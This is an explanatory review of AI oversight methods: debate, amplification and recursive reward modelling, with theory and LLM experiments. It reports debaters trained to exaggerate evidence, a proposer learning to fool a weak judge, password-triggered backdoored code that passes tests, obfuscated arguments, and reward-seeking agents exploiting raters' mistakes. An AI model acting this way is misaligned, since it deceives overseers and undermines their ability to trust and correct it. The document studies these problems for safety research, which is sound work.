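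Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that people's judgements are imprecise, and that one should distrust any argument that depends precisely on many of them. Researchers who combine the results of many studies already check whether their conclusion still holds when they leave out any one study. For code, the proposer could supply many tests, so that the code is probably right even if a few tests are poor evidence. But code with a backdoor that responds only to a secret password would pass nearly any set of tests, and the aggregator "if most tests pass, the code is safe" would be wrong.

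Redundant evidence is the most general way known to make an argument stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that if enough independent pieces of evidence support every human judgement in an argument, some version of the argument is stable. That version replaces each judgement with a majority vote over the evidence, an error-correcting method that goes back to von Neumann. Their post used the earlier definition of stability, under which such votes could make errors shrink from level to level. Under the corrected definition, even a unanimous vote over 99 items has a sensitivity of 99/50, so errors nearly double in the worst case.

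Somebody also has to know that the pieces of evidence are independent. The judge cannot establish this by assessing each item separately, because ten tests that one model wrote may all miss the same bug while each looks sound by itself. The proposer must also be able to answer the sub-claims. Irving pointed out that without this requirement, one could rewrite any problem in the arithmetic used to prove IP = PSPACE, which would give every claim plenty of independent evidence that no debater could evaluate.

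Barnes and Christiano wrote in 2020 that they could trust an argument only if it was small enough to search or robust enough to be correct unless it had many flaws. Fractional block sensitivity defines "robust" precisely, and the lower bound shows that they were right when human judgement is treated as a black box. They also believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

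A proposer can lose when defending a true claim if the support for it is delicate. If exactly 50 of 99 papers support the modelling assumption and ρ is 4, a proposer who reports this truthfully loses immediately. One could raise ρ to 50, but with three levels that would require about 576,000 runs instead of 293. The proposer may also find a more stable argument, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect training to push it to look for one.

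If there is no such argument, a single run gives the proposer an incentive to exaggerate. With one level of splitting, it could answer "yes" and claim 66 supporters, 16 of them falsely, and the critic would catch it 24% of the time. If it instead answered "no" and claimed that 66 papers fail to support the assumption, 17 of them falsely, the critic would catch it 26% of the time. Both strategies do far better than an honest report, and the right answer does only slightly better than the wrong one. Enough repetitions would defeat both claims, so the user would not be misled. But a developer who rewards the proposer after each run would teach it to exaggerate its evidence whenever the correct answer is a close call.

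## Whether training leads debaters to honest play

Debate training can produce honest debaters only if two claims hold. The first is that the proposer gives right answers when both sides play at equilibrium. The second is that the training procedure actually brings the debaters to an equilibrium. Most theorems about debate concern only the first claim.

Either claim can be true without the other. Simple learning rules will bring both players of the light-bulb game to equilibrium, but without a bulb tester, the proposer still earns 1/3 for a false claim at that equilibrium. Chess has an equilibrium in which both sides play perfectly, but nobody has shown that any chess program plays it.

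Researchers disagree about how much this kind of work can achieve. gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) records an August 2026 debate between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the 2000s. Yudkowsky expects current human institutions to be unable to align superhuman AI, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. A learning theorem can't settle this disagreement, because it applies only if a developer trains the debaters as the theorem requires and has a judge as reliable as it assumes.

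### Learning without regret

Suppose the proposer and the critic play the light-bulb game 300 times, and the critic always points at the slot that has held the dead bulb most often so far. A proposer that notices this will put the dead bulb in a different slot every time, so the critic never finds it. After 300 games the dead bulb has been in each slot about 100 times, so a critic that always pointed at slot one would have won about 100 games. Those roughly 100 missed wins are the critic's *external regret*, the difference between its score and the score the best single action would have achieved against the same opponent moves.

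The critic can avoid this by adding a random number to each slot's count before picking the highest. It still favours slots that have worked, but the proposer can no longer predict its choice. This method is called Follow the Perturbed Leader, and its average regret per game shrinks towards zero. If both players of a zero-sum game use methods with this property, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

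A debater has far more than three options. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, treat every possible statement as an action, so statements of 1,000 bits give N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ actions, and no program can keep a count for each. They assume instead that the learner has an optimization oracle, which takes the opponent's past moves and returns the best reply to them. In practice, a language model would serve as the oracle. Exact best replies are not enough, for the same reason the predictable critic failed. If the oracle adds random noise to the score of every action before choosing, the regret after T games is at most a constant times √(T ln N). Ignoring the constant, the average regret for 1,000-bit statements falls below 0.01 after about 7 million games.

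Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that limits *internal regret*, which measures how much a player would have gained by switching to a particular other action every time it played a given one. Limiting internal regret is unnecessary in a zero-sum debate, but it could matter if the debaters' rewards were not exact opposites, for instance because one debater had a latent objective. In experiments with language models, adding noise improved debate outcomes in some settings.

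In *The Hidden Game Problem*, Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) look for a faster method for games where only a few strategies are good. They assume a hidden set of r strategies, each of which earns more than any strategy outside the set, whatever the opponent does. Their example is the set of grammatical sentences. The learner starts with an arbitrary strategy and keeps adding best replies. Every best reply belongs to the hidden set, so the learner finds good strategies without searching through the rest.

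Their regret bound is a constant times √(T r³ log r), which does not depend on N. It covers *swap regret*, a stricter measure that allows a different replacement for every action. But the bound is useful only if r is smaller than roughly the cube root of T. With a million debates, that means about 40 strategies, far fewer than the number of grammatical sentences. The hidden set also contains whatever the judge rewards most, so the learner will find confident lies if the judge favors them.

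### What the regret bounds take for granted

In both papers, a call to the oracle counts as a single step. When a false claim rests on an obfuscated argument, the critic's best reply is to name the flawed step in the argument, which a critic with limited computing power cannot do. This assumption therefore removes the main difficulty described in the last two sections.

The bounds also apply to average play over all of training. In the light-bulb game, the players could keep switching slots in response to each other forever while the averages settled at one third for each slot. A developer who deploys the final version of the proposer may therefore get one that is far from equilibrium. Deploying a version picked at random from the whole training run would match the theorem better, but I doubt many developers would want to do this.

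Small rewards for honesty make learning slower. In prover-estimator debate with three levels and a sensitivity limit of 4, an honest proposer is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/256. Debaters with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies would need about 450 billion games to reduce their regret to 1% of that reward, again ignoring the constant.

The payoff table stays the same throughout, as if the debaters argued about one question millions of times. Lechner and colleagues point out that debaters in this model never have to learn what the judge accepts, and that the equilibrium answer is correct only by assumption.

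### Learning what the judge accepts

In the model that Lechner and colleagues propose, the questions keep changing and the judge is unknown. Each round goes like this:

1. The environment poses a question.
2. The proposer predicts the answer.
3. The debaters exchange a fixed number of arguments.
4. The judge announces a verdict, which both debaters see.
5. The environment records whether the prediction was right, but does not reveal it.

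The debaters start with a list of possible judges, one of whom is the real judge. For each possible judge, the right answer to a question is the one that a proposer could defend before that judge against any reply. The measure of success is the total number of wrong predictions.

For example, suppose the debaters face the same yes-or-no question every round. Either the answer is "no", or it is "yes" and exactly one of four arguments, A to D, proves it. The judge rules "yes" only if one of the debaters presents the valid proof. Two debaters who cooperate can predict "yes" and present A and B, then predict "no" and present C and D. If the judge rules "no" both times, the answer is "no" and the first prediction was wrong. If the judge rules "yes" in either round, the answer is "yes" and the second prediction was wrong. The debaters make one mistake either way, and from then on they know the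 answer.

A *debate tree* generalises this. Each node contains a question and the verdict on the previous debate. One edge leads out of the node for each combination of prediction and transcript the debaters could produce next. The environment chooses the questions and verdicts, but at least one possible judge must agree with all the verdicts along a path. A path's score is the largest number of mistaken predictions under any such judge. The depth of the tree is the lowest score of any path, which is the number of mistakes the environment can force.

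The *debate learning dimension*, d, is the greatest depth of any such tree. Lechner and colleagues prove that d equals the lowest limit on mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee if they don't choose at random. With four candidate arguments d is 1, and with 4d candidates it is d. The score has to include past mistakes as well as future ones, because the debaters never see the right answers and so cannot tell which of their predictions were wrong.

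This information-theoretic result gives the number of mistakes an ideal learner would make with unlimited time to search the tree. A language model trained by gradient descent could make many more.

### A critic that does not try

In most work on debate, the proposer incurs a loss when the judge rejects its answer, and the critic incurs a loss when the judge accepts it. Lechner and colleagues show that minimizing worst-case losses can fail badly when the debaters have to learn.

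In their example, the proposer has two arguments for each answer to a single question. One argument is conclusive, meaning the judge gives the right answer whatever the critic replies. With the other, the judge adopts the critic's reply. The proposer doesn't know which argument is which, so it picks one of the four combinations of answer and argument at random and changes only when it loses.

Suppose the critic always agrees with the proposer. One time in four, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument. The critic agrees, the judge accepts the answer, and the proposer repeats it forever. Over T rounds the debaters therefore make at least T/4 mistakes on average.

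This useless critic is as good as any other by the worst-case measure, because every critic loses every round to an honest proposer with a conclusive argument. Lechner and colleagues propose measuring the critic's regret instead, which leaves out the rounds that no reply could have won. A critic without regret has to contradict the proposer whenever doing so would win the round, and the proposer then finds the right combination after 1.5 losses on average.

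In general, the number of mistakes is at most the proposer's losses plus the critic's regret. Mistakes occur only in rounds that the critic could have won. Because exactly one side loses each round, every such round adds one either to the proposer's losses or to the critic's regret.

The new objective is hard to use in practice because a developer can't calculate the critic's regret without knowing whether a winning objection existed. A developer who knew that would have little need for the critic. The silent critic in the safety case poses the same difficulty.

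### Partners instead of opponents

Lechner and colleagues also describe a case where they say opposed debaters cannot learn but cooperating ones can. On one special question, the judge announces the right answer whatever the debaters argue. There are also endless ordinary questions, all with the answer "no". On each of these, one of two arguments is safe from any objection, but the proposer can only guess which.

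Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because one verdict on the special question reveals its answer. When the debaters are opposed, the proposer can lose half of its debates on ordinary questions however well it plays, so its worst-case regret is at least T/2. A proposer that flips a coin each time it gets the special question also has a worst-case regret of T/2, so it counts as optimal even though it is wrong half the time if that question keeps coming up.

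But a proposer that remembers the first verdict on the special question also has optimal worst-case regret, and it makes at most one mistake. So the theorem shows only that optimal worst-case regret does not require opposed debaters to learn, not that opposition prevents them from learning. I think this is only a weak reason to train debaters as partners, and two cooperating models could also agree on the same lie.

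### A few wrong verdicts

Mistakes by the judge are a more serious problem. Take the earlier question with 100 candidate arguments, so that d is 25. Suppose an adversary changes the judge's first ten rulings of "yes" to "no". The debaters then have to present the valid proof eleven times before they hear that it is valid. Since they don't know which argument it is, they have to try all of them about that many times. By the formula in the proof, they make about 250 mistakes over 1,000 rounds, so the debaters are wrong about 25% of the time when the judge is wrong only 1% of the time.

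In general, k wrong verdicts can cause on the order of d × k mistakes. Lechner and colleagues also give a method whose expected number of mistakes is at most 16 × d × k. It runs 4k copies of the learner, predicts whatever most of them predict, and lets one randomly chosen copy argue and see the verdict.

Wrong feedback does much less harm in ordinary online learning, where the learner predicts an answer and is then shown the right one, except in k corrupted rounds. The learner makes at most k mistakes plus a term of order √(kL) + L, where L is the Littlestone dimension, the counterpart of d. If L is 25 and k is 1,000, the extra term is about 180 times a constant, whereas in a debate with d = 25, 1,000 wrong verdicts could cause about 25,000 mistakes. As k grows, the extra mistakes in online learning become negligible relative to k, and the learner's error rate approaches that of the feedback.

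The difference arises because an ordinary learner gets information in every round, whereas the debaters in this example learn little until someone presents the one valid proof. An adversary only needs to corrupt the few verdicts given when that proof appears. If the judge instead made random errors in 1% of rounds, it would miss the proof only one time in a hundred. A judge who consistently rejects a certain kind of valid argument, perhaps because they dislike its conclusion, is closer to the adversary.

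Random errors can also do damage. In another example, every question has the same answer, and on each question one of the four possible pairs of arguments misleads the judge. Debaters who argue at random and predict the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes in total on average, however long they continue. But if the judge also gives the wrong answer in a random third of the rounds, whatever the debaters argue, only 3/4 × 2/3, or half, of the verdicts are right. The debaters then learn nothing from the verdicts and are wrong half the time. With any error rate below a third, the majority of verdicts would eventually be right.

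### Selecting debates instead of training debaters

Experiments can test some of this, although training debaters takes a lot of computing power. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a substitute for training. It generated many debates about each question and worked out which ones a better-trained debater would have chosen.

The main tests used 28 questions on programming, formal proofs in Lean, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about patterns on a grid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, read each finished debate and gave a probability that the proposer was right. The debates took about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question. The group then evaluated this tree from the inside out:

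1. For each critique, the proposer takes the best of r rebuttals. The judge's average probability after this choice is the critique's score.
2. For each solution, the critic takes the critique with the lowest score out of m. The average result is the solution's score.
3. The proposer takes the solution with the highest score out of n.
4. The group calculates how often the chosen solution is actually correct.

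A higher n, m or r represents more training for that player, and a value of 1 represents no training. No new samples are needed, because the probability of each choice can be calculated from its rank. If 50 solutions are ranked from worst to best, the k-th solution is the best of n random draws with probability (k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ. For the top solution, this probability is 2% when n is 1 and 18% when n is 10.

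When the proposer optimized against the judge alone, its accuracy on the puzzles rose by about 20 percentage points. On the programming questions, it won more often but was right less often, so it was learning to fool the judge. Adding a critic reversed this drop in accuracy. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and the puzzles, but lowered it on the Lean proofs. To check whether debate did better only because it used more text, the group gave a lone proposer a larger thinking budget. Debate still did better on programming and the puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the Lean proofs.

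Optimizing the critic made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy. To see how this can happen, suppose the judge alone scores a wrong solution 0.9 and a right one 0.8. Each solution has two possible critiques. The wrong one scores 0.3 after one critique and 0.7 after the other, and the right one scores 0.6 and 0.8. With an average critic, the right solution leads 0.7 to 0.5. With the strongest critic, it leads 0.6 to 0.3. The stronger critic widens the gap, but the proposer picks the right solution in both cases.

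This evidence is weaker than it may look. With rebuttals, optimizing the critic seemed to help a little on programming, but the sampling noise was too large to tell whether the effect was real. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a trained critic may become useful only when the proposer has learned to exploit an untrained critic. Selecting among 50 solutions may not produce a proposer that does this. It also cannot reveal a trick that works on the judge for every question, which real training could find and reinforce.

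### One good objection

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested whether debate helps a weaker model, the judge, label answers as correct or incorrect. No model was trained on the labels. The proposer attempted a programming problem or a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles. A second copy of the same model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave its reasons. In the comparison condition, a form of consultancy, the proposer defended its own solution to the judge without a critic.

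The table gives the gain in macro-F1, a score that averages performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by accepting every answer. The last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked something for themselves.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, solution only | Judge checked, with one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
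| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 78% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 98% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 67% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 61% | 25% |

In one successful debate, a program had to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. It rejected only values of s below n, although the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that no such tree exists, and rejected the program.

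In a failed debate, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge wrote a table of checks that included a special case for n = 0, which the program did not contain, and dismissed the objection.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the objection instead of summarising it. The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at writing them, but that alone wasn't enough for debate to help. With only five pairs, this is little more than a plausible pattern. The gain for the first pair also shrank when the judge had a simpler prompt.

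Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening message agreed with judges who read the full debate 94% to 99% of the time.

### Reinforcement learning with small models

Guan and Hou trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, as debaters in prover-estimator debates about multiple-choice questions on long passages of text. Larger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge.

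Training ran for up to 100 iterations, updating the critic in every iteration and the proposer in every fifth. The critic's penalty was the squared difference between its probability and the larger models' answer, so always outputting 50% would give a penalty of 0.25 per sub-claim. The proposer's reward depended on exposing the critic's errors and on reaching correct answers.

Neither the proposer nor the critic learned much. The critic's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no upward trend. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Runs with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models looked similar, with rewards near zero. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the critic answered close to 50% at every level.

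Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives are structurally mismatched with how language models learn, and that scale alone does not explain the failure. I think their evidence is too weak to support this. A proposer that stays almost the same in training has not learned any strategy, good or bad. They themselves list small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards as limitations, and the 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations.

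Their training also departed from the protocol by teaching the critic from labels for the individual sub-claims instead of giving it the opposite of the proposer's reward. The game was therefore not zero-sum, so the equilibrium theorem does not apply to it.

### Where the experiments disagree

The two studies with larger models reached different conclusions about rebuttals, perhaps partly because they measured different things. Elasky and colleagues counted changes in a yes-or-no verdict on one solution, while Arcadia Alignment used the judge's probabilities to rank 50 solutions. A rebuttal that moves a probability from 0.6 to 0.7 doesn't change the verdict but can change the ranking.

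The judges also worked differently. Arcadia Alignment's judge had to give its probability without first reasoning in writing, so it may have needed a rebuttal to supply some of that reasoning. The critics in that study also wrote without thinking first, and they often raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, which made the judge suspicious of them. A rebuttal has more to correct in such a debate than in one where the critic can agree with the solution, as in the study by Elasky and colleagues.

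The contrast between Arcadia Alignment's gains and Guan and Hou's failure probably has more to do with the models. Selection works only if some of the 50 solutions are good and the judge's scores at least roughly reflect this. Reinforcement learning needs the same, and a model that cannot split a claim into relevant parts has few good attempts to reinforce. Guan and Hou's critic, whose guesses were near 50%, also had little knowledge to offer a judge, and Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from debate in that condition.

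The null result on optimizing the critic does not contradict the theorems that require the critic to play close to its best reply. Arcadia Alignment's untrained critic was already a capable model instructed to find flaws, unlike the critic in Lechner and colleagues' example, which agrees with everything.

None of the three experiments set out to include arguments whose flaw the critic could not find. Discussing prover-estimator debate, Irving wrote that earlier oversight experiments had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem" of obfuscated arguments, and hoped for datasets built to probe it. Guan and Hou list the lack of such a benchmark as a limitation of their study. The programming and puzzle questions are also poorly suited to studying the problem, because a single failing input or wrong square usually refutes a bad answer.

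## Comparison with amplification and recursive reward modelling

Amplification and recursive reward modelling break hard questions into easier ones, as debate does, but their models assist a person instead of arguing against each other. Beth Barnes said on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021) that debate is closely related to amplification. Christiano and colleagues see the main difference as who answers the sub-questions. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each one, while in debate the answers come from a debater defending a particular answer to the main question.

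### Amplification

Amplification trains a model X with the help of a person H, in two alternating steps. In the amplify step, H receives a question, asks X a series of sub-questions and combines the replies into an answer. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for H and X working together. In the distil step, X learns to predict H's answer from the question alone. The next amplify step uses the improved X.

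Because a person's time is expensive, a second model, H′, learns to imitate how H picks sub-questions and combines replies. Four processes then run in parallel:

1. H answers some questions with X's help, and the software records every sub-question, reply and answer.
2. H′ trains on these records.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains on the questions and answers from step 3.

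One test amounts to repeating the same shuffle of 64 cards and asking where a card ends up after, say, 32 shuffles. H, which in these tests was a short hand-written algorithm, queries X for the card's position after 16 shuffles, and then for where a card in that position goes after 16 more. X's answers are random at first, but H can look up the result of a single shuffle, so X soon learns to answer for two shuffles, then four, and so on.

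Across five such tasks, H made between 6,000 and 24,000 decisions, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned the tasks in almost as few training steps as ordinary training. These tasks split up neatly, so the result does not show that people can split up messy real questions.

If the distil step worked perfectly, X would answer every question exactly as H does with X's help, that is, X = Amplifyᴴ(X). This equation describes a person who consults copies of themselves, who consult further copies, and so on. Researchers call this ideal HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Training expands only one level of this tree of consultations at a time and relies on X to have learned the levels below.

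The equation can have bad solutions. Any X satisfies it if H always repeats the question to X and copies the reply. One of the tests, finding the shortest route through a network, comes close to this because H chooses the first stop on the route by asking X the same question. But H then compares the reply with an alternative, such as a random neighbouring stop, and keeps whichever seems closer to the destination, so the answers can improve.

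### Recursive reward modelling

In recursive reward modelling, the user rates the work of a first agent, A₁, without help. A reward model learns to predict these ratings, and A₁ trains to get a high predicted rating. A₁ then helps the user rate the work of A₂, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on.

Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train the assistants in the same way, with simpler assistants if necessary. The result is a tree of evaluation tasks, with "How good is this novel?" at the top and questions such as "Is this plot summary accurate?" further down.

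The tasks must cover everything the user cares about, because the agent may neglect or exploit any aspect that nobody assesses. For example, if no assistant checks for plagiarism, the agent might easily get a high rating by copying an old novel.

Leike and colleagues regard their method as a form of amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation. The user has to recognise good work but not show how to produce it, so the agent may find solutions that nobody in the tree would have thought of. They expect imitating an expert's reasoning to produce agents that are easier to understand and trust but may not be economically competitive.

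### Ten thousand invoices

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether all of a company's invoices are genuine. The company has ten divisions, each with ten departments, each with ten teams, each with ten invoices. The question therefore breaks down into a tree of width 10 and depth 4, with 10,000 invoices at the bottom.

In HCH, the auditor asks ten copies about the divisions, each copy asks ten more about the departments, and so on. The tree has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 nodes, each with a copy of the auditor.

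In debate, the proposer claims that all the invoices are genuine and says the same of each division. The critic picks a division, the proposer answers for its ten departments, and the critic picks again. After the critic's fourth choice, the judge reads the chosen invoice. The path to it has five nodes, and the proposer has answered for 41 nodes, leaving out the other 11,070.

Recursive reward modelling needs five agents. A₁ checks single invoices, which the auditor can also do. A₂ reports on teams, A₃ on departments, A₄ on divisions and A₅ on the whole company. To rate a report by A₅, the auditor reads it alongside ten assessments by A₄, one for each division.

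| | Amplification | Debate | Recursive reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | A question and ten replies | The transcript of one path, and one invoice | A report and ten assessments |
| What the person gives | An answer | A verdict | A rating |
| What trains on it | A model that imitates the answer | A proposer and a critic with opposite rewards | A reward model, and an agent that seeks a high predicted rating |
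| Nodes involved each time | 11 (11,111 in the ideal) | 5 on the path | 11 |

Now suppose that one invoice comes from a supplier that does not exist, and that whoever first checks it takes it for genuine.

In HCH, the copy that reads the invoice reports that it is genuine. Nobody else reads the invoice, so the copy above clears the team, the next clears the department, and the auditor at the top wrongly answers "yes". In the trained version, X learns the mistake from the person and will probably repeat it on similar invoices.

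In recursive reward modelling, A₁ approves the invoice, and the auditor, who is also fooled, gives A₁ a high rating. If A₂ then reports the fake, its report contradicts A₁'s assessment and may get a low rating. The same can happen at every level up to A₅, so the agents learn not to report such fakes. The effect would be worse if the agents paid invoices instead of reporting on them, because they could get high ratings for paying the fakes.

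In debate, a proposer that mistakes the fake invoice for a genuine one will lose to a critic that can identify it, provided the judge can recognise the fake once the critic points to it. If the critic can tell only that there is a fake somewhere and picks an invoice at random, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the right one. If the judge also mistakes the fake for a genuine invoice, the critic loses even when it finds the right one.

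False alarms affect HCH and debate differently. Suppose every invoice is genuine, but a person has a 0.01% chance of wrongly calling any one of them fake. With 10,000 independent checks, HCH gives the wrong answer 63% of the time. In debate, the judge reads only one invoice, so the verdict is wrong only 0.01% of the time, as long as nobody can predict the mistakes. But if the same genuine invoices always look fake to the judge, a capable critic will look for one of them to show the judge. Debate then also fails 63% of the time, because that is how often the company has at least one such invoice.

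A single mistake would not affect any of the methods on a question that tolerates errors, such as whether most of the invoices are genuine.

### Which problems each method could solve

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) compared these methods by the hardest class of problems each can handle in principle. Hubinger treated the person as a polynomial-time algorithm and assumed perfect models, as in the PSPACE result for debate. A method reaches a class if, for every problem in it, the person has some strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly. A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), raised the class for amplification and recursive reward modelling from PSPACE to EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time.

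| Method | Class reached | Main assumption | Key step of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | PSPACE | Perfect players and a debate of polynomial length | The players take turns, and the judge checks one ending |
| Amplification with ordinary messages ("weak HCH") | EXP | X perfectly imitates an exponentially deep tree | Each person asks about single memory cells |
| Recursive reward modelling | EXP | A perfect reward model, and an agent that maximises it | The ratings make the agent imitate amplification |
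| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Copies of a debater cannot communicate | The proposer commits to an exponentially long proof |
| Amplification with pointers ("strong HCH") | R | Unlimited storage | Short messages refer to memory of any size |

(NEXP allows exponentially long proofs, and R covers everything an algorithm can decide in a finite time. Hubinger proved only that the methods reach at least these classes.)

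In the first proof for amplification, each copy of the person receives the full contents of a computer's memory, carries out one step and passes the result to the next copy. This works only if the memory fits into a message of polynomial length. In the follow-up, the person asks about individual memory cells, so the memory never has to be written out. To find what one cell holds after step *i*, the person asks what the machine was doing at step *i* − 1 and what the relevant cell held then. Even if the program runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the step number has at most 31 digits, so every question is short.

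But the tree of questions is then 2¹⁰⁰ levels deep, so a debate that followed one path down it would need 2¹⁰⁰ rounds. If the tree can have only polynomially many levels, HCH is also limited to PSPACE, for the same reason as debate. Conversely, Chandra and colleagues proved that their branching machines decide exactly the problems in EXP if they have polynomial memory and no time limit. The gap between amplification and debate in the table therefore comes from how deep a tree each proof allows, and is weak evidence that consulting is more powerful than arguing.

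In one version of recursive reward modelling, the agent is its own assistant, and the person rates each answer by how close it is to the one they would have given with the agent's help. An optimal agent gives that answer because it gets the highest rating, so the proof for amplification also applies. Leike and colleagues compare a version with a fixed chain of assistants to a formula with alternating quantifiers. A₂ proposes some work, A₁ responds with an assessment, and the user evaluates both, much as in a debate with two moves.

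With pointers, a message can contain the location of a text instead of the text itself, and that text can contain more pointers. The copies can then work on a memory of any size while each reads only a small part of it.

### Cross-examination

The cross-examination result started from a practical problem. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes a debate about whether a tub of water overflows when air escapes from a floating iceberg. The dishonest debater claimed that the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg's displacement" could mean that of the ice alone, which does increase, or that of the ice and the trapped air together, which does not. The dishonest debater could choose whichever meaning made the step under attack true.

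Cross-examination lets a debater ask the question to a copy of its opponent that has not seen the later debate. If the copy answers "the ice alone", the honest debater attacks the conclusion that the water spills over. If it answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. The questioner can ask about ten times and choose which reply to show the judge, so inconsistent replies also help the questioner.

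A map-colouring problem shows why this extends debate to NEXP. Suppose a short program describes a map of 2¹⁰⁰ countries by computing whether any given two share a border. The proposer claims that the map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match. The colouring would be too long to write down, but the critic can ask one copy of the proposer for one country's colour and a second copy for a neighbour's.

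If valid colourings exist, honest copies can all use the same one, such as the first in alphabetical order, and the critic will find nothing wrong. If no valid colouring exists, any consistent set of answers gives some pair of neighbours the same colour. A perfect critic can predict the answers and ask about that pair. If the copies answer inconsistently, the critic can ask several of them about one country until two disagree. In either case, the judge needs to read only two answers and run the border program at most once.

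Barnes and colleagues worried that this game has no equilibrium for training to reach, which would make a guarantee about equilibrium play of little use. A dishonest debater benefits if its answers match those of its own copies but its opponent, which is also a copy of the same model, cannot predict them. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, in which both members of a team must make the same move but cannot coordinate in secret. A single player could stay unpredictable by rolling a die, but team-mates could not secretly share the result.

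### Why equal classes do not mean equal safety

Amplification and recursive reward modelling reach the same complexity class in Hubinger's table, but the fake invoice affected them differently. Amplification trains a model to imitate a person, so the model copies the person's mistake, while recursive reward modelling trains an agent to seek high ratings, so the agent may also learn to exploit the mistake. Complexity classes do not capture this difference because the analysis assumes a perfect model of a person who makes no mistakes, which leaves nothing to exploit.

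Assuming perfect models also hides how quickly small errors build up. The proof for EXP relies on chains of up to 2¹⁰⁰ answers, each depending on the one before. If X independently got one question in a million wrong, a chain of a few million answers would almost certainly contain a mistake. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this in their experiments. H and X together were slightly less accurate at each level than X was one level below, because they needed several correct replies to get one answer right.

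A reader of Hubinger's post objected that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P, no real model can play at the equilibrium of these methods, so arguments about equilibrium would not establish that a real trained model is safe. Another reader replied that results about optimal models are still useful, just as proofs that a learning algorithm would succeed with unlimited data and computing power make the algorithm more trustworthy even though nobody can meet those conditions.

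The second reader had a different objection to treating a person as a polynomial-time algorithm. Complexity classes describe how effort grows with the size of a problem, but a person runs out of time and attention at a particular size. A person can solve a small logic puzzle of a type that is hard in general, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, even though that task is classed as easy.

### Obfuscated arguments without an opponent

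Barnes and Christiano believe that obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw nobody can locate, may limit amplification as well as debate. Suppose a person uses copies of a model to check an obfuscated argument with 1,000 steps. Each copy examines one step and assigns it a 99.9% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. The person would get the same estimates for a sound argument whose steps were equally hard to check, and so could not tell the two arguments apart.

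Amplification has an advantage here because a model that only imitates cannot gain reward by building such an argument, whereas a dishonest debater can. The person may still accidentally split a question in an unhelpful way. The more likely problem is that X knows something from experience that no manageable tree of questions can justify. Amplification then has to do without that knowledge or accept it without checking.

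The advantage disappears if X trains to maximise a reward based on Amplifyᴴ(X), which Christiano and colleagues expect many important applications to require. X can then earn a reward for anything the copies fail to notice.

Recursive reward modelling has the same weakness, probably to a greater degree. In debate the critic can be as capable as the proposer, but Aₖ₋₁ is an earlier agent, trained on narrower tasks than the agent it helps to evaluate. If Aₖ writes a research paper with a subtle flaw, Aₖ₋₁ may be less able to find it than a copy of Aₖ. Leike and colleagues suggest that developers could instead train all the agents together, or use copies of one agent as different players in an adversarial game. This would make the method much more like debate.

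As in debate, hidden flaws do less damage when the argument is stable, whether a critic, a copy of X or an assistant checks it.

### Combining the methods

Cross-examination already combines debate with amplification. The debaters argue, but the copy being questioned answers without seeing the rest of the debate, like a copy of X in amplification. This independence stops the proposer from adapting its answers to each attack.

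Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to split up the evaluation of a piece of work and another, a critic, point out what the plan leaves out. For the fantasy novel, the critic could note that nobody is checking for plagiarism. A person who read only the assistants' reports would have no reason to notice the omission.

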